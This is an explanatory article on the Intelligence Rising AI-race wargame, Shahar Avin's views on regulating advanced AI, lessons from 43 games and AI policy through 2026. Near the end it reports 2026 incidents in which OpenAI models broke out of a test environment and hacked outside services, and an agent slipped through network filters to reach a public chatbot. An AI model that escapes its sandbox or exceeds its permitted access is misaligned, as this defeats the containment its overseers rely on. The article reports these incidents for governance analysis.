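# Shahar Avin on the governance lessons of the Intelligence Rising wargame

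## How the game began and how it is played

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise, a discussion-based role-play game, about competition to develop very advanced AI. Teams act as governments and technology companies, normally American and Chinese ones, and decide what to research and whom to trust. A game takes about four hours and covers roughly ten years of imagined history. Armies have taught strategy with war games since the late eighteenth century, and business and medicine have since adopted role-play for training.

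Shahar Avin, who helped create the game, works at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to humanity's survival. In 2022 he told Michaël Trazzi, host of the interview series The Inside View, what running the game had taught him about AI races and regulation. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what three facilitators, who run the sessions, learned from 43 games. The weight either account deserves depends a good deal on the game's rules and on who played.

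Avin was an engineer at Google before he turned to existential risk, according to *Shahar Avin on how to strategically regulate advanced AI*, a post of extracts from the interview. He has a doctorate in the history and philosophy of science. A University of Cambridge biography lists him as co-lead author of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a policy report from 2020, and of an earlier one from 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. He is now an assistant research professor at CSER, according to *Shahar Avin*, his staff page at the Institute for Technology and Humanity.

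### Why a game

Avin's case for a game comes from *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024; first published in 2019), which reviews the ways people try to picture the future of AI. He found fault with most of them. Novels and films have to entertain, and they tend to give AI a body, which draws attention away from algorithms and networks. Experts writing within one discipline argue carefully, but their predictions fare poorly, partly because each has a limited view. Surveys of experts show what they think but not why, and all the estimates could be wrong in the same way. Workshops, scenarios and role-plays looked more promising to him, provided that they were realistic and combined evidence from several fields.

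*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) lists five conditions under which role-play suits a problem, taken from earlier writing on games and forecasting. The outcome depends on the interacting decisions of several agents, nobody has a clear list of the options, many complex organisations may have to work together, large changes lie ahead, and the decision-makers are in conflict. AI arguably meets all five. Forecasters can extrapolate small changes from past examples, but they have few examples to draw on for a change on the scale of electricity, and no single expert can think through every way in which a dozen rivals might react to one another.

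### From free-form play to written rules

The first session took place in July 2017, when Avin visited the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research group on humanity's long-term prospects, and played out an AI future with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, who both worked there. It "did not end well", according to CSER's page on the game, *Intelligence Rising*. The survey article came out two years later, so it probably better explains why the experiment grew into a designed game than how it started.

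For the next two years the game had almost no rules. Avin and his collaborators ran more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 people at each. Players chose their own roles (presidents, generals, company heads, campaigners, UN officials) and could attempt whatever they liked. A game ran for four to eight turns of one or two years each. The facilitator decided what the players' actions achieved, sometimes with the help of a random number generator, and narrated the result. Players had to be realistic but not timid. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10% likely to happen. In a debrief after the game, the facilitator revealed whatever had stayed hidden, and players could dispute how their moves had turned out.

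In one such game, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The scenario ended in 2035, with unemployment at 17.1% and a universal basic income that kept most people content. China was about to settle 10,000 people on Mars. The press reported that somebody had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), and sources put their confidence in its safety at anywhere from 25% to 75%.

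Games like this ranged widely, but Avin and colleagues found them hard to compare and too dependent on the facilitator's own view of the world. So in September 2019 a larger group spent a five-day design sprint at FHI turning the free-form exercise into a tabletop game with fixed teams, a research system and scores. A grant from the Long Term Future Fund, then part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, supported the project. The team held a second sprint in February 2020, weeks before the pandemic made tabletop play impossible, and began testing an online version that April. In-person games resumed in 2022, with players using laptops or phones to access the same digital materials.

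### The rules

Four teams play the game. Two represent the United States and China, and two represent companies, typically Alphabet and Tencent, though Microsoft and Baidu have also been used. In the 2020 version, the named characters were a president and a defence minister for each state, and a chief executive and a head of the AI laboratory for each company.

Every team has a budget and scores for soft power (influence), hard power (military strength) and cyber power (the ability to attack or defend computer systems). It also has AI "talent", which in the later rules stands for researchers, data and compute (the chips and processing capacity used to train and run AI systems). Each turn represents two years. In a turn, a team uses these resources to take two policy actions, which are freely worded moves such as a treaty, a law or a cyber operation, and separately allocates its talent to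 research. The limit on policy actions is deliberate, since a government that uses both actions to win an election has none left for AI.

Research follows a technology tree, a chart of AI advances in which earlier work unlocks later capabilities. In the 2020 version, the chart branched into technologies with their own products and capabilities, and a team rolled one die for each unit of talent it had put into a project. Players often found the growing list of options overwhelming and picked at random, or took the first target that seemed good enough. The online version reduced the chart to two lanes of numbered levels, one for language and models of the world, the other for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in increasingly complex environments.

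The fourth and highest level is radically transformative AI (RTAI), which has effects on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. One form is AGI, which in the game means a single system that pursues goals as an agent. The other is comprehensive AI services (CAIS), Eric Drexler's term for a broad collection of specialised systems that together do what a general intelligence could. The designers set the pace of research faster than their own median forecasts, partly so that the geopolitics would still look familiar when RTAI arrived.

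The online designers also added "concerns", which are harmful consequences of AI applications, such as disinformation or lost jobs, that players can try to reduce. Unaddressed concerns and hostile acts between the United States and China lower global stability, a shared score that starts at 7 out of 10. The 2020 game had a cruder version of this score called "world chaos". Every second turn, which is every four years in the game, the American government team faces an election. A die decides the result, but the facilitator takes account of circumstances such as unrest over unemployment or foreign interference. The players may then have to act for a new president from the other party.

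### One turn, step by step

A turn takes about half an hour. The facilitator describes the state of the world, and the teams negotiate in whatever pairs or groups they like. Each team then commits to its two policy actions and its research allocation without knowing what the others have chosen. Under the online rules, a team may keep at most one of its two actions secret. The facilitator resolves everything at once, reports secret results only to the team concerned, adjusts the scores and narrates the next two years.

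Gruetzemacher and colleagues list typical moves from real games, and a plausible early turn can be pieced together from them:

- The American government offers more visas to AI researchers.
- Alphabet opens research hubs in Europe and Africa.
- Tencent pays for university scholarships and recruits through its popular video games.
- The Chinese government publicly invests in semiconductor manufacturing and, in secret, launches a cyber operation to infiltrate Alphabet and copy its research.

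Three of the four teams are thus bidding for the same scarce researchers, and the fourth is trying to take the results without them.

Under the online rules, which players receive as a set of slides titled *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the facilitator then rolls several six-sided dice for an action and counts each 5 or 6 as a success. Each die has a one-in-three chance of success. If the facilitator gives China's operation three dice and requires at least one success, the chance that it works is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. If it does work, Alphabet's players may not know that it happened.

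Suppose also that Alphabet has put its talent into a "General Language Model", one of the first-level cards in the language lane. If the project succeeds, Alphabet gains one unit of talent and can then develop a product, "Prompt Continuation", worth one point of budget, and a capability, "Automated Propaganda", worth one point of soft power. A team that leads in research can thus turn its results into money and influence and use both for more research. If someone develops automated propaganda, the facilitator may well present the governments with a disinformation concern on the next turn, which they will have to address with a policy action.

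Some moves need more than one roll. When the American team tries to nationalise a company, for example, the facilitator may ask for an extra check to represent opposition in Congress, or a contest of soft power to represent the company's legal challenge. China's team generally faces no such obstacle. The difference reflects the designers' view of the two political systems, and it makes nationalisation easier for China's team from the start of the game.

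### How a game ends

According to the slides, the game runs for four to six rounds, although CSER describes sessions that often cover ten to fourteen years, which would be five to seven rounds. A team wins by keeping its score in budget or one of the three powers three points above the next highest for a full turn, or by safely developing AGI or CAIS. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero, or if any team develops one of these systems without sufficient safety measures. There is no separate prize for a good outcome that all four teams share. These rules build in race dynamics, the pressure on competitors to move faster and spend less on safety because others may get there first.

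The safety check matters most in the endgame, the last turns of a session, when one or more teams are close to RTAI. It is a dice roll that decides whether a deployed RTAI system is safe. Teams can prepare for it through safety research, which is part of the technology tree, but this research draws on the same talent as their other work. In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offers the deploying team the option to wait. If several teams deploy on the final turn, each rolls separately, and a single unsafe system leads to a bad ending for everyone. Facilitators have judged the degree of safety differently, so a team's odds depended partly on who ran its game.

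The optional defection check applies to agreements. After the parties sign one, such as a treaty to slow down AI research, the facilitator asks each party in secret whether it complies or cheats. Cheating is easier if the parties put little effort into verification when they negotiated.

### Who played the 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed games played between September 2020 and July 2024. All of these games used the online rules, including those played in person. Avin facilitated 20 of them, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, some of them jointly.

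| Type of group | Games |
|---|---|
| University courses | 7 |
| Think tanks and NGOs | 7 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| Non-academic training courses | 6 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 5 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

There is no category for government bodies. Officials may have attended some sessions, but the typical player was a student, a trainee or a researcher. The five conferences were run by the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members already worry about AI risk or work on it. Conference games had 20 to 60 participants and most others had 8 to 12, in teams of two or three.

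Britain hosted 21 of the games, the United States seven, Belgium three, Sweden two, and France and Singapore one each. Another eight were fully remote. Groups heard of the game by word of mouth, which kept it within circles already interested in the subject. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or AI governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. At most four games had no players with such a background.

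### Changes since 2023

In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which draws on newer research into policies for governing the most advanced AI systems. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left out every game that used it, so their findings describe players who had to invent their own policies. A team given a chart of worked-out options might well behave differently.

The game's creators set up a British charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, in 2022 and transferred the materials and intellectual property to it in 2024. CSER now counts five versions of the game, including an educational board game and a free-form role-play for senior decision-makers. The charity has also taken up other subjects. In June 2026 it appeared with Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency at SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026), a session built around Science 2030, a newer role-play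 about the next five years of AI in science.

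## The 2022 interview: why Avin wants rules in place before AI accelerates

The Inside View published Trazzi's interview with Avin in September 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and while the European Union was still debating its AI Act. CSER announced it as a conversation partly about applying lessons from the role-plays to the governance of transformative AI. In the published highlights, though, Avin tied none of his views to a particular game. He argued from economics, computer security and the way governments already regulate medicine and transport. It therefore makes more sense to treat the games as a test of his views than as their source, and they are most relevant to what he said about timing.

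### Rules before the explosion

Avin regards complying with regulation as an ordinary burden of working in a risky field. He pointed out that digital devices could not work together without standards, and that nobody could get about safely without traffic rules. The founders of a medical AI start-up expect inspectors and know they could be jailed for breaking the rules.

He compared a rapid advance in AI to an explosion, because anyone who wants to regulate either has to do so before it happens. Once AI is transforming the world from month to month, he said, it is too late to regulate it unless regulators have very powerful AI of their own to help them follow events.

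Acting early has its own difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. People understand a technology poorly while it is still easy to steer, and by the time they understand it, too much depends on it to change it easily. Avin hoped to find a point in between, and he suggested ways to make the timing less critical.

One suggestion was to write rules that officials can update. By 2022 governments had begun to care about AI because of bias and privacy, and he did not want their laws to still cover only those issues in a world of giant drone swarms and manipulative chatbots. He wanted either the rules or the bodies that wrote them to be able to take on new risks quickly. His other suggestion was to have supporters of regulation already in positions of power when the moment comes, so that nobody has to start persuading the government from outside.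 In mid-2023 he was himself discussing a secondment to the British government, as he disclosed in *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* (2023).

American politics has since shown that both suggestions are vulnerable to a change of government. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. A new administration can quickly undo rules that the previous one made quickly, and allies in government tend to leave when the government changes. In the games, too, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that elections disrupted the American team's long-term plans and that a change of president could set back its AI policy.

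### Governments in the games

The 43 games broadly support the claim about timing. Government teams made policy slowly and mostly in reaction to the last problem. Some paid attention to safety at first but later dropped it. In one example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, global stability had fallen from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. At that rate it would reach zero, and everyone would lose, around the sixth or seventh turn, about when a session ends. The facilitators concluded that states and the public will always be catching up with the previous generation of AI unless they control the pace of progress or invest in anticipating what comes next.

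A sceptic can reply that the designers wrote this result into the rules. A government team gets two policy actions per turn, which gives it only eight to twelve in a whole game for treaties, spying, elections and everything else. Concerns usually appear only after somebody has developed the technology behind them, and the designers deliberately sped up AI progress. The record is also not independent of Avin, who was a facilitator and a co-author.

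The objection is right that the game can't show how many years a real legislature would need, because the designers chose the number. But the teams were free to choose how to spend their moves. A government could have set up a testing agency or a licensing system on the first turn, before any concern appeared. The players knew that RTAI was coming, and many of them had a background in the field, but they still mostly dealt with whatever had just gone wrong. They had a reason to, since neglected concerns can lose the game for everybody, yet stability tended to fall anyway. This is modest evidence that a government can know about a distant risk and still spend its time on nearer ones.

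The EU's record is better evidence of how fast regulation moves than the game is. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 with no specific rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Legislators wrote most of those rules after ChatGPT appeared. Developers' duties took effect in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could fine developers of these models from August 2026. That is more than five years from proposal to enforcement, or between two and three turns of the game, so the lag the designers built into the game looks realistic.

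### The case against acting early

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025 and has since joined OpenAI, draws the opposite lesson from the same uncertainty. He told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that nobody yet knows enough about the technology's shape or economics to govern it, and that bad early rules could lock society into a brittle order. Legislators might guard against rogue AI when the real danger is concentrated power, or regulate models by training compute when they should be regulating companies.

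*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), distinguishes two ways a hasty rule can fail. It may not reduce the risk that prompted it, or it may reduce that risk but harm other things society values.

Updatable rules solve only part of this problem. If legislators set a threshold too low, an agency can raise it, and the AI Act lets the Commission do so without a new law. If they chose the wrong thing to regulate, changing the threshold does not help, and by then companies and agencies have organised their work around the old rule. Avin was more worried about the United States than about Europe, because Europe regulates more heavily, but he thought that this also explained why Europe has no very large technology companies.

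In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock describe the dilemma much as Avin does and look for a middle way between the two positions. They want governments to build the capacity to regulate now but hold back most of the rules. Governments would collect reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, learn to test models before release and write definitions that an agency can change faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Taxpayers would pay most of the cost, whereas Avin would charge the developers.

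This plan avoids many of the errors that Ball fears. But it is slow, because a government with plenty of experts and few binding rules would still have to pass more during the explosion. Winter and Bullock therefore want regulators to have flexible powers in advance. This revives some of Ball's worry, because somebody has to decide now what those powers cover.

### Unpublished research

Waiting for better information also assumes that it will arrive, which Avin doubted. Publishing a result brings a company reputation, talent and the chance to build on other people's improvements, but keeping it secret lets the company continue the work without its rivals knowing. He guessed that companies do not always disclose everything, and he warned against inferring from the large amount of published research that all research is public. If he is right, a regulator who waits for public evidence of a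 dangerous capability may not act until some time after a company has developed it.

The facilitators came to a similar view. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that people who rely on public information probably have a limited or mistaken picture of what is going on. The games add little support for this, since the rules hide each team's research choices. Company teams also often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally, which is stronger evidence because no rule told them to do so.

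More recently, the worry has extended from unpublished results to unannounced models. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball criticised a voluntary American programme that tests models during the 30 days before deployment. Intelligence agencies, mainly the National Security Agency, run it, and the government is to keep the details classified. He feared that officials might one day test models the public does not know exist against standards nobody may disclose. Ball, a leading critic of early rules, thus shares Avin's concern about hidden research, and thinks the wrong kind of testing could increase the secrecy.

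Legislators have begun to act on this problem by requiring developers to tell officials more, though the public may not learn more as a result. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold, which may be well before release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to regularly send state officials summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

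### Compute and data

Avin thought governments would find compute much easier to regulate than data. A GPU, the type of chip used to train most AI models, is a physical object that has to be made in a factory, while anyone can copy a folder of data at almost no cost.

Compute is also easy to add up. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100, performs about 10²¹ operations in a month. Ten thousand such chips need about a month to reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" and imposes extra duties. California's threshold is 10²⁶. A regulator who knows how many chips a company used, and for how long, can estimate whether a model passed either threshold without examining the model.

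Such a count measures effort, which is only a rough guide to danger. As researchers find more efficient methods, a model below the threshold can do what once took a model well above it. The advantage Avin described also ends when training does, so controlling compute helps a government most before a model exists. A trained model is a file, and a thief can copy it like any other data. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the theft of models and algorithmic secrets among the most common events in their games. They also found that disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it, and made the world less stable.

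### Fines and red tape

Avin wanted developers to pay in two ways. A "misalignment fine" would charge a company for the harm its system causes, so that the public does not bear the cost. Under "alignment red tape", before deploying a system for profit, a company would have to pay to prove that the system is safe, secure and aligned, meaning that it does what people intend. More powerful systems would require more proof.

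Fines alone are a poor deterrent for the worst harms because a company can't pay more than it is worth, however much damage it causes. Proof of safety in advance would fill that gap, but some of Avin's other remarks suggest it would be hard to supply. He told Trazzi that large, complex and opaque systems can go wrong in many more ways, and that even provably secure software can fail because its designers made a bad assumption about the hardware. Narrow AI systems can also undermine one another when one reacts to side effects that another's designers did not foresee. If so, no developer can strictly prove safety, and a regulator has to decide how much evidence is enough.

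The newest American arrangement leaves much of that decision open. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, as a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The accord and the two laws compare as follows:

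| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California's frontier AI law | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Six companies |
| Main safety duties | Test the model, assess and reduce its risks | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Set up a safety team and hire an outside auditor |
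| Official approval before release | No | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | None |

Both laws punish a breach of duty whether or not anyone is harmed, so neither contains quite the fine Avin had in mind. California's fine is also small, up to about 0.2% of revenue per violation for a company with revenue just above $500 million. The state's legislature came closer to his idea in 2024 with SB 1047, which tied its heaviest penalties to actual harm or an imminent threat of it and set them as a share of the model's training cost, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In Europe, a revised product liability directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, makes software companies compensate people injured by their defective products.

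Outside auditors are the nearest American equivalent of red tape. Stanford HAI recommends third-party audits with government oversight because they let officials verify what companies claim. Under the accord, companies hire their own auditors, and the minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline. An auditor without an agreed standard can report what a company does but has little basis for calling it inadequate.

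Avin has since proposed stricter rules. Under the blueprint for regulation that CSER announced in July 2023, a developer must have permission to train high-risk models before it trains a large new model. Companies that supply compute must check who their customers are and block any developer without that permission. None of the three regimes in the table requires such permission before training. The plan covers only civilian models within one country. Avin listed geopolitical conflict caused by the fear of falling behind among the threats it does not address, and players of Intelligence Rising face that situation from the first turn.

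## What players did in 43 games: racing, secrecy and broken agreements

Gruetzemacher and colleagues group the behaviour that recurred in their games into twelve clusters. Most of the clusters fit a single sequence, though they don't say that any one game went through them all. The sequence starts with companies competing for researchers and chips, and in quite a few games it ended with an attack on whichever side was about to deploy RTAI.

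### From recruitment to attack

Every team tried to build up its AI talent, and companies favoured research projects that would attract more of it. When all research was public, a race between the companies almost always developed. The facilitators had seen something similar at DeepMind in 2019, where a critical mass of good researchers attracted others, so a lead tended to grow. In later years they thought compute did more than talent to separate the leaders from the rest. Teams fought over compute in most games, and the designers eventually added a separate mechanism for it at a participant's request.

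Governments rarely left the companies to race alone. In most games they backed their own country's companies with money, contracts or partnerships. In a large minority, the two states competed directly and often tried to nationalise a company, because the companies' research was stronger than their own.

The teams settled into national blocs. Players for China and for Tencent or Baidu spent most of their turns planning together around the same table, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams and nobody had told them to cooperate. The American government's players, by contrast, had to spend the early turns persuading the American companies to agree on a joint strategy, and the companies often wanted something in return, such as light regulation. In quite a few games, the companies agreed to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for government resources. They also acted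 behind their government's back much more often than the Chinese companies did. Most players came from Europe and North America, so this contrast may partly reflect their idea of how a Chinese company behaves.

Once the blocs had formed, a bloc could lose its research lead if a rival broke into its computers. Both governments and companies used cyber power to spy from early on, and governments sometimes also bribed a rival's employees. Late in the game, one bloc surprisingly often led in research while the other led in cyber power. Even when laboratories and governments pooled their defences, they could still lose the dice roll. Many victims learned only near the end that a rival had copied years of their work. The facilitators also found that building up cyber power could destabilise a game more than building up armed forces, possibly because a state can prepare cyber attacks in secret.

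In around a third of the most recent games, China acted against Taiwan mainly because of compute, and its forces seized the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. This set Western companies back considerably, and China gained if it could restart production. The facilitators still do not consider Taiwan decisive.

Company players mostly delayed safety research. They told both governments, including the rival one, that it was important, but put most of their talent into the basic research that would unlock the next level. As RTAI came close, they hurriedly assigned talent to the safety technologies they had skipped, or tried to get governments to pay for them. Each company had a reason to hold back, because rivals would benefit from any safety research it shared without doing any of the work. Teams also could not count on borrowing another team's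 safety research at the last minute. A laboratory may keep such research private because it reveals something about capabilities, and a method designed for one system takes time to adapt to another.

The side in second place then had to decide whether to let the leader deploy. In a typical example, China and Tencent discover that Alphabet is pursuing RTAI and jointly launch a cyber operation to halt the project or steal it. Some of these conflicts escalated to involve troops and autonomous weapons and, in a few games, nuclear weapons. The side in second place usually feared that RTAI would give its rival a decisive advantage, and the rival had not promised anything about how it would use RTAI. Sometimes a state attacked because it thought the leading companies were neglecting safety.

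War never improved the outcome of a game. When war broke out, teams lost computing capacity, researchers and safety research, and everyone had a reason to deploy AI in a hurry. The facilitators often saw the leading side's very strong safety efforts fail because the side that was behind started a conflict. The games left them much more worried about a direct war over AI.

### Why several winners can be worse than one

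In many games, more than one team reached RTAI on the final turn. This could happen, for example, because someone had published a breakthrough that several companies could use, or because of a last-minute theft. Each extra team meant another safety check, and one failed check was enough to make the outcome bad.

If each of n teams has the same independent chance p of deploying a safe system, the chance that all of them do is pⁿ. For example, if p were 0.8, the chance would be 80% with one team, 64% with two and 51% with three. For three teams to match the 80% chance of one, each would need a chance of about 93%.

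The teams' chances are independent in the game, where each team rolls separately. Real developers use many of the same methods, so their systems might be safe or unsafe together, which would bring the figure for three teams closer to 80%. Theft could lower the figure. If a thief copied a model without the safety work that went with it, and had only a 50% chance of success, then two careful teams and the thief would all succeed 32% of the time.

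On these numbers, it is better if fewer teams deploy. But a lone leader is the most obvious target for an attack, so a large lead does not by itself make a race safe.

### Why nobody waited

No team chose to delay deploying RTAI because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators almost always offered the option. Many players knew the subject well, and in almost every game at least one team argued for safety. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues also write that games often went better when players paused development before anyone reached AGI or CAIS.

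These two findings are compatible because the decisions came at different times. An early pause came before any team had a system to deploy, when the teams could stop together and had time to check one another's safety work. By the end, a team had to decide alone whether to deploy, and its rivals were perhaps one turn behind or had already hacked its computers.

The pressure to deploy can be strong. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has a 0.8 chance of being safe now, and that another turn of safety research would raise this to 0.95. A team that cares only about winning will compare 0.8 with 0.95 multiplied by its chance of still being ahead next turn. It does better to deploy now if it sees more than about a 16% risk of losing its lead by then.

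It is hard to tell how much the early pauses themselves helped. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not count them, and they call such caution "perhaps less realistic". Groups that agreed to pause may also have been unusually cooperative, so they might have done better than average without pausing.

The rules also discourage waiting, because a team gets no credit for a good future that someone else brings about, and a session has to finish in an afternoon. The 16% figure depends on this scoring, which treats losing the lead as losing everything. In a footnote, Gruetzemacher and colleagues accept that the game is "implicitly zero sum", meaning that one side's gain tends to be another's loss, and say that deceit is to be expected in such games.

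The games are poor evidence of how often real companies would race, but better evidence of what happens to safety once people believe they are in a race. The game is not strictly zero-sum, since an unsafe system makes every team lose and several teams can succeed on the same turn. Players who took the shared loss seriously had some reason to wait, but none of them did. The games cannot separate players' wish to win from their fear of what a rival would do with RTAI. A version that gave all four teams credit for a safe ending would help to do that.

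### Agreements that came late

Players often tried to negotiate an end to the competition, but usually only once RTAI was close. After competing in the earlier turns, they had little time left and little trust in each other. In these late talks, they usually failed to find terms that satisfied both states.

Players in a few games agreed to slow down or to develop RTAI jointly. When the facilitator then ran a defection check, usually at least one team with substantial research capacity defected. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty not to push capabilities further until all the safety research is complete, but secretly carries on. The check may have given some players the idea of cheating, but it also exposed a weakness in the agreements, because the teams most able to break them were the ones it was most important to restrain. Some of these deals collapsed into cyber or military conflict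 in the closing minutes.

American elections made agreements harder to rely on. In the turns before an election, the American team sometimes used its policy actions only to improve its party's chances. The facilitators found a change from a Democratic to a Republican president especially disruptive, because other states could no longer count on earlier agreements. The disruption depended on how the players portrayed the new president, and even American players were not good at switching between parties. The pattern therefore partly reflects what the players expected of each party, though a treaty partner cannot know whether the next president will keep existing agreements, whichever party wins. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, Gruetzemacher said race conditions were "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States".

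The facilitators concluded that the best chance of a good ending comes from recognising the problem early, building trust over years and then signing treaties with rigorous verification. Players seldom prioritised laboratory audits, although these are one obvious way to detect cheating. Verification also has limits, because even when nobody broke an agreement, a dice roll typically still decided whether RTAI was safe.

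The facilitators also came to want a second kind of promise, that whoever develops RTAI first will guarantee the autonomy of rival states, whether or not they are democracies. This is meant to remove the runner-up's reason to attack, since a state that expects to survive its rival's victory has less to gain from a war. Although the facilitators live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, they grew more accepting of a Chinese victory under such a guarantee, partly because China's players tended to be more careful about safety. They reasoned that losing the race but keeping one's own system of government is far better than a global catastrophe.

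The facilitators doubt that anybody could easily enforce this promise. If China agreed to let Western states build their own RTAI and then built it first, it would have less reason to keep its word just when nobody was strong enough to hold it to the agreement. The parties would therefore have to build the guarantee into the systems beforehand, and each would have to inspect the other's most sensitive national-security project to verify this. They say such cooperation has no precedent.

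They also ask how much autonomy would be enough. If China did not allow independent Western systems after all, Western states might have to use a Chinese one that followed Chinese censorship rules. Territorial disputes are another obstacle, because Russia is trying to annex its neighbours' land and China does not accept Taiwan's sovereignty. Either might refuse a treaty that froze existing borders.

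### Pauses and declarations in 2026

Unlike the teams in the game, OpenAI paused some of its training when something went wrong. In July 2026, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

A broader pause followed in September. On the 20th, an AI agent that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run, then suspended all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*.

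This shows that a leading company can stop by itself in the middle of a race, but OpenAI's decision was much easier than the players'. OpenAI paused its research in response to a specific fault that it could fix, while the players had to decide whether to give up the chance to deploy a finished system before their rivals. The pause also lasted only 11 days, about 1.5% of a two-year turn. It most resembles the early pauses that helped in the games, although those were long enough for thorough safety checks.

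OpenAI has also proposed doing safety work earlier than the players did. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to document the safety of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs before continuing them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) agrees that the work has to start sooner. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks now emerge during development itself. AISI is not seeking to make its recommendations mandatory.

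Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further that September and urged the whole industry to slow down. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, by White, reports that other major developers backed him and that policymakers' reactions were mixed. Company players in the games made speeches about safety too, so the support matters less than what the companies will let others check. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access similar to an employee's. This is closer to the verification the facilitators wanted than what the players usually agreed to.

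Amodei and the facilitators disagree about China. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he rejects a full stop partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The facilitators would rather make coming second less damaging. His position is easier to defend to an American audience and doesn't rely on a promise that nobody can enforce, but it leaves China with the motive that led runners-up to attack in the games.

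The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France, is a broader agreement. Its signatories promise to work on a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to share warnings of serious incidents. Developers also promise to build in ways to shut their models down, including during training. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, while Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies.

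Of the two governments and four companies that players usually represent, only Microsoft signed the declaration. It sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA told Stanciuc that it lacks enforcement power. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so a reluctant company could decline. The most useful provision against cheating may be the governments' promise of confidential channels for whistleblowers. These would let employees report a company that is breaking its word, a role that no player has in the game.

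The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not limit what either side builds.

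## How much the games can show about the real world

Gruetzemacher and colleagues mainly collected what three experienced facilitators thought they had learned from the games. Axios therefore overstated the case in March 2025 when it reported that the project "validates growing alarm among many observers" about reckless competition in AI. Validating that alarm would require comparing the games with real events.

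### How the facilitators drew their lessons

Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher assessed a game they had designed. Each listed impressions separately, and they then grouped them in a session led by the fourth author, Alexander Saeri. Gruetzemacher and colleagues set three questions: what decision-makers need to know about the next ten years of AI, which storylines and strategies kept recurring, and how running the game had changed the facilitators' views.

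The facilitators were sensible to start separately, because a confident colleague can easily shape what others remember. They had also seen mostly different games. Their individual totals add up to 54 for 43 games, so at least 32 games had only one of them in charge. If all three recalled that companies neglected safety, they were mostly recalling different groups of players.

The facilitator also decides what the players' actions achieve. Three people who spent years building a game together probably share ideas about, for example, how easily a cyber attack leads to war, and those ideas would have shaped the wars they saw. Some war games guard against this by using separate adjudicators, but in Intelligence Rising one person usually facilitates and adjudicates.

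Written reports exist for only 17 of the 43 games. For the other 26, the facilitators had to rely largely on memory, and dramatic events such as a nuclear war are easier to remember than routine negotiations over visas. The facilitators also mostly report that something happened "often" or "in most games", which could mean anything from 22 games to 42.

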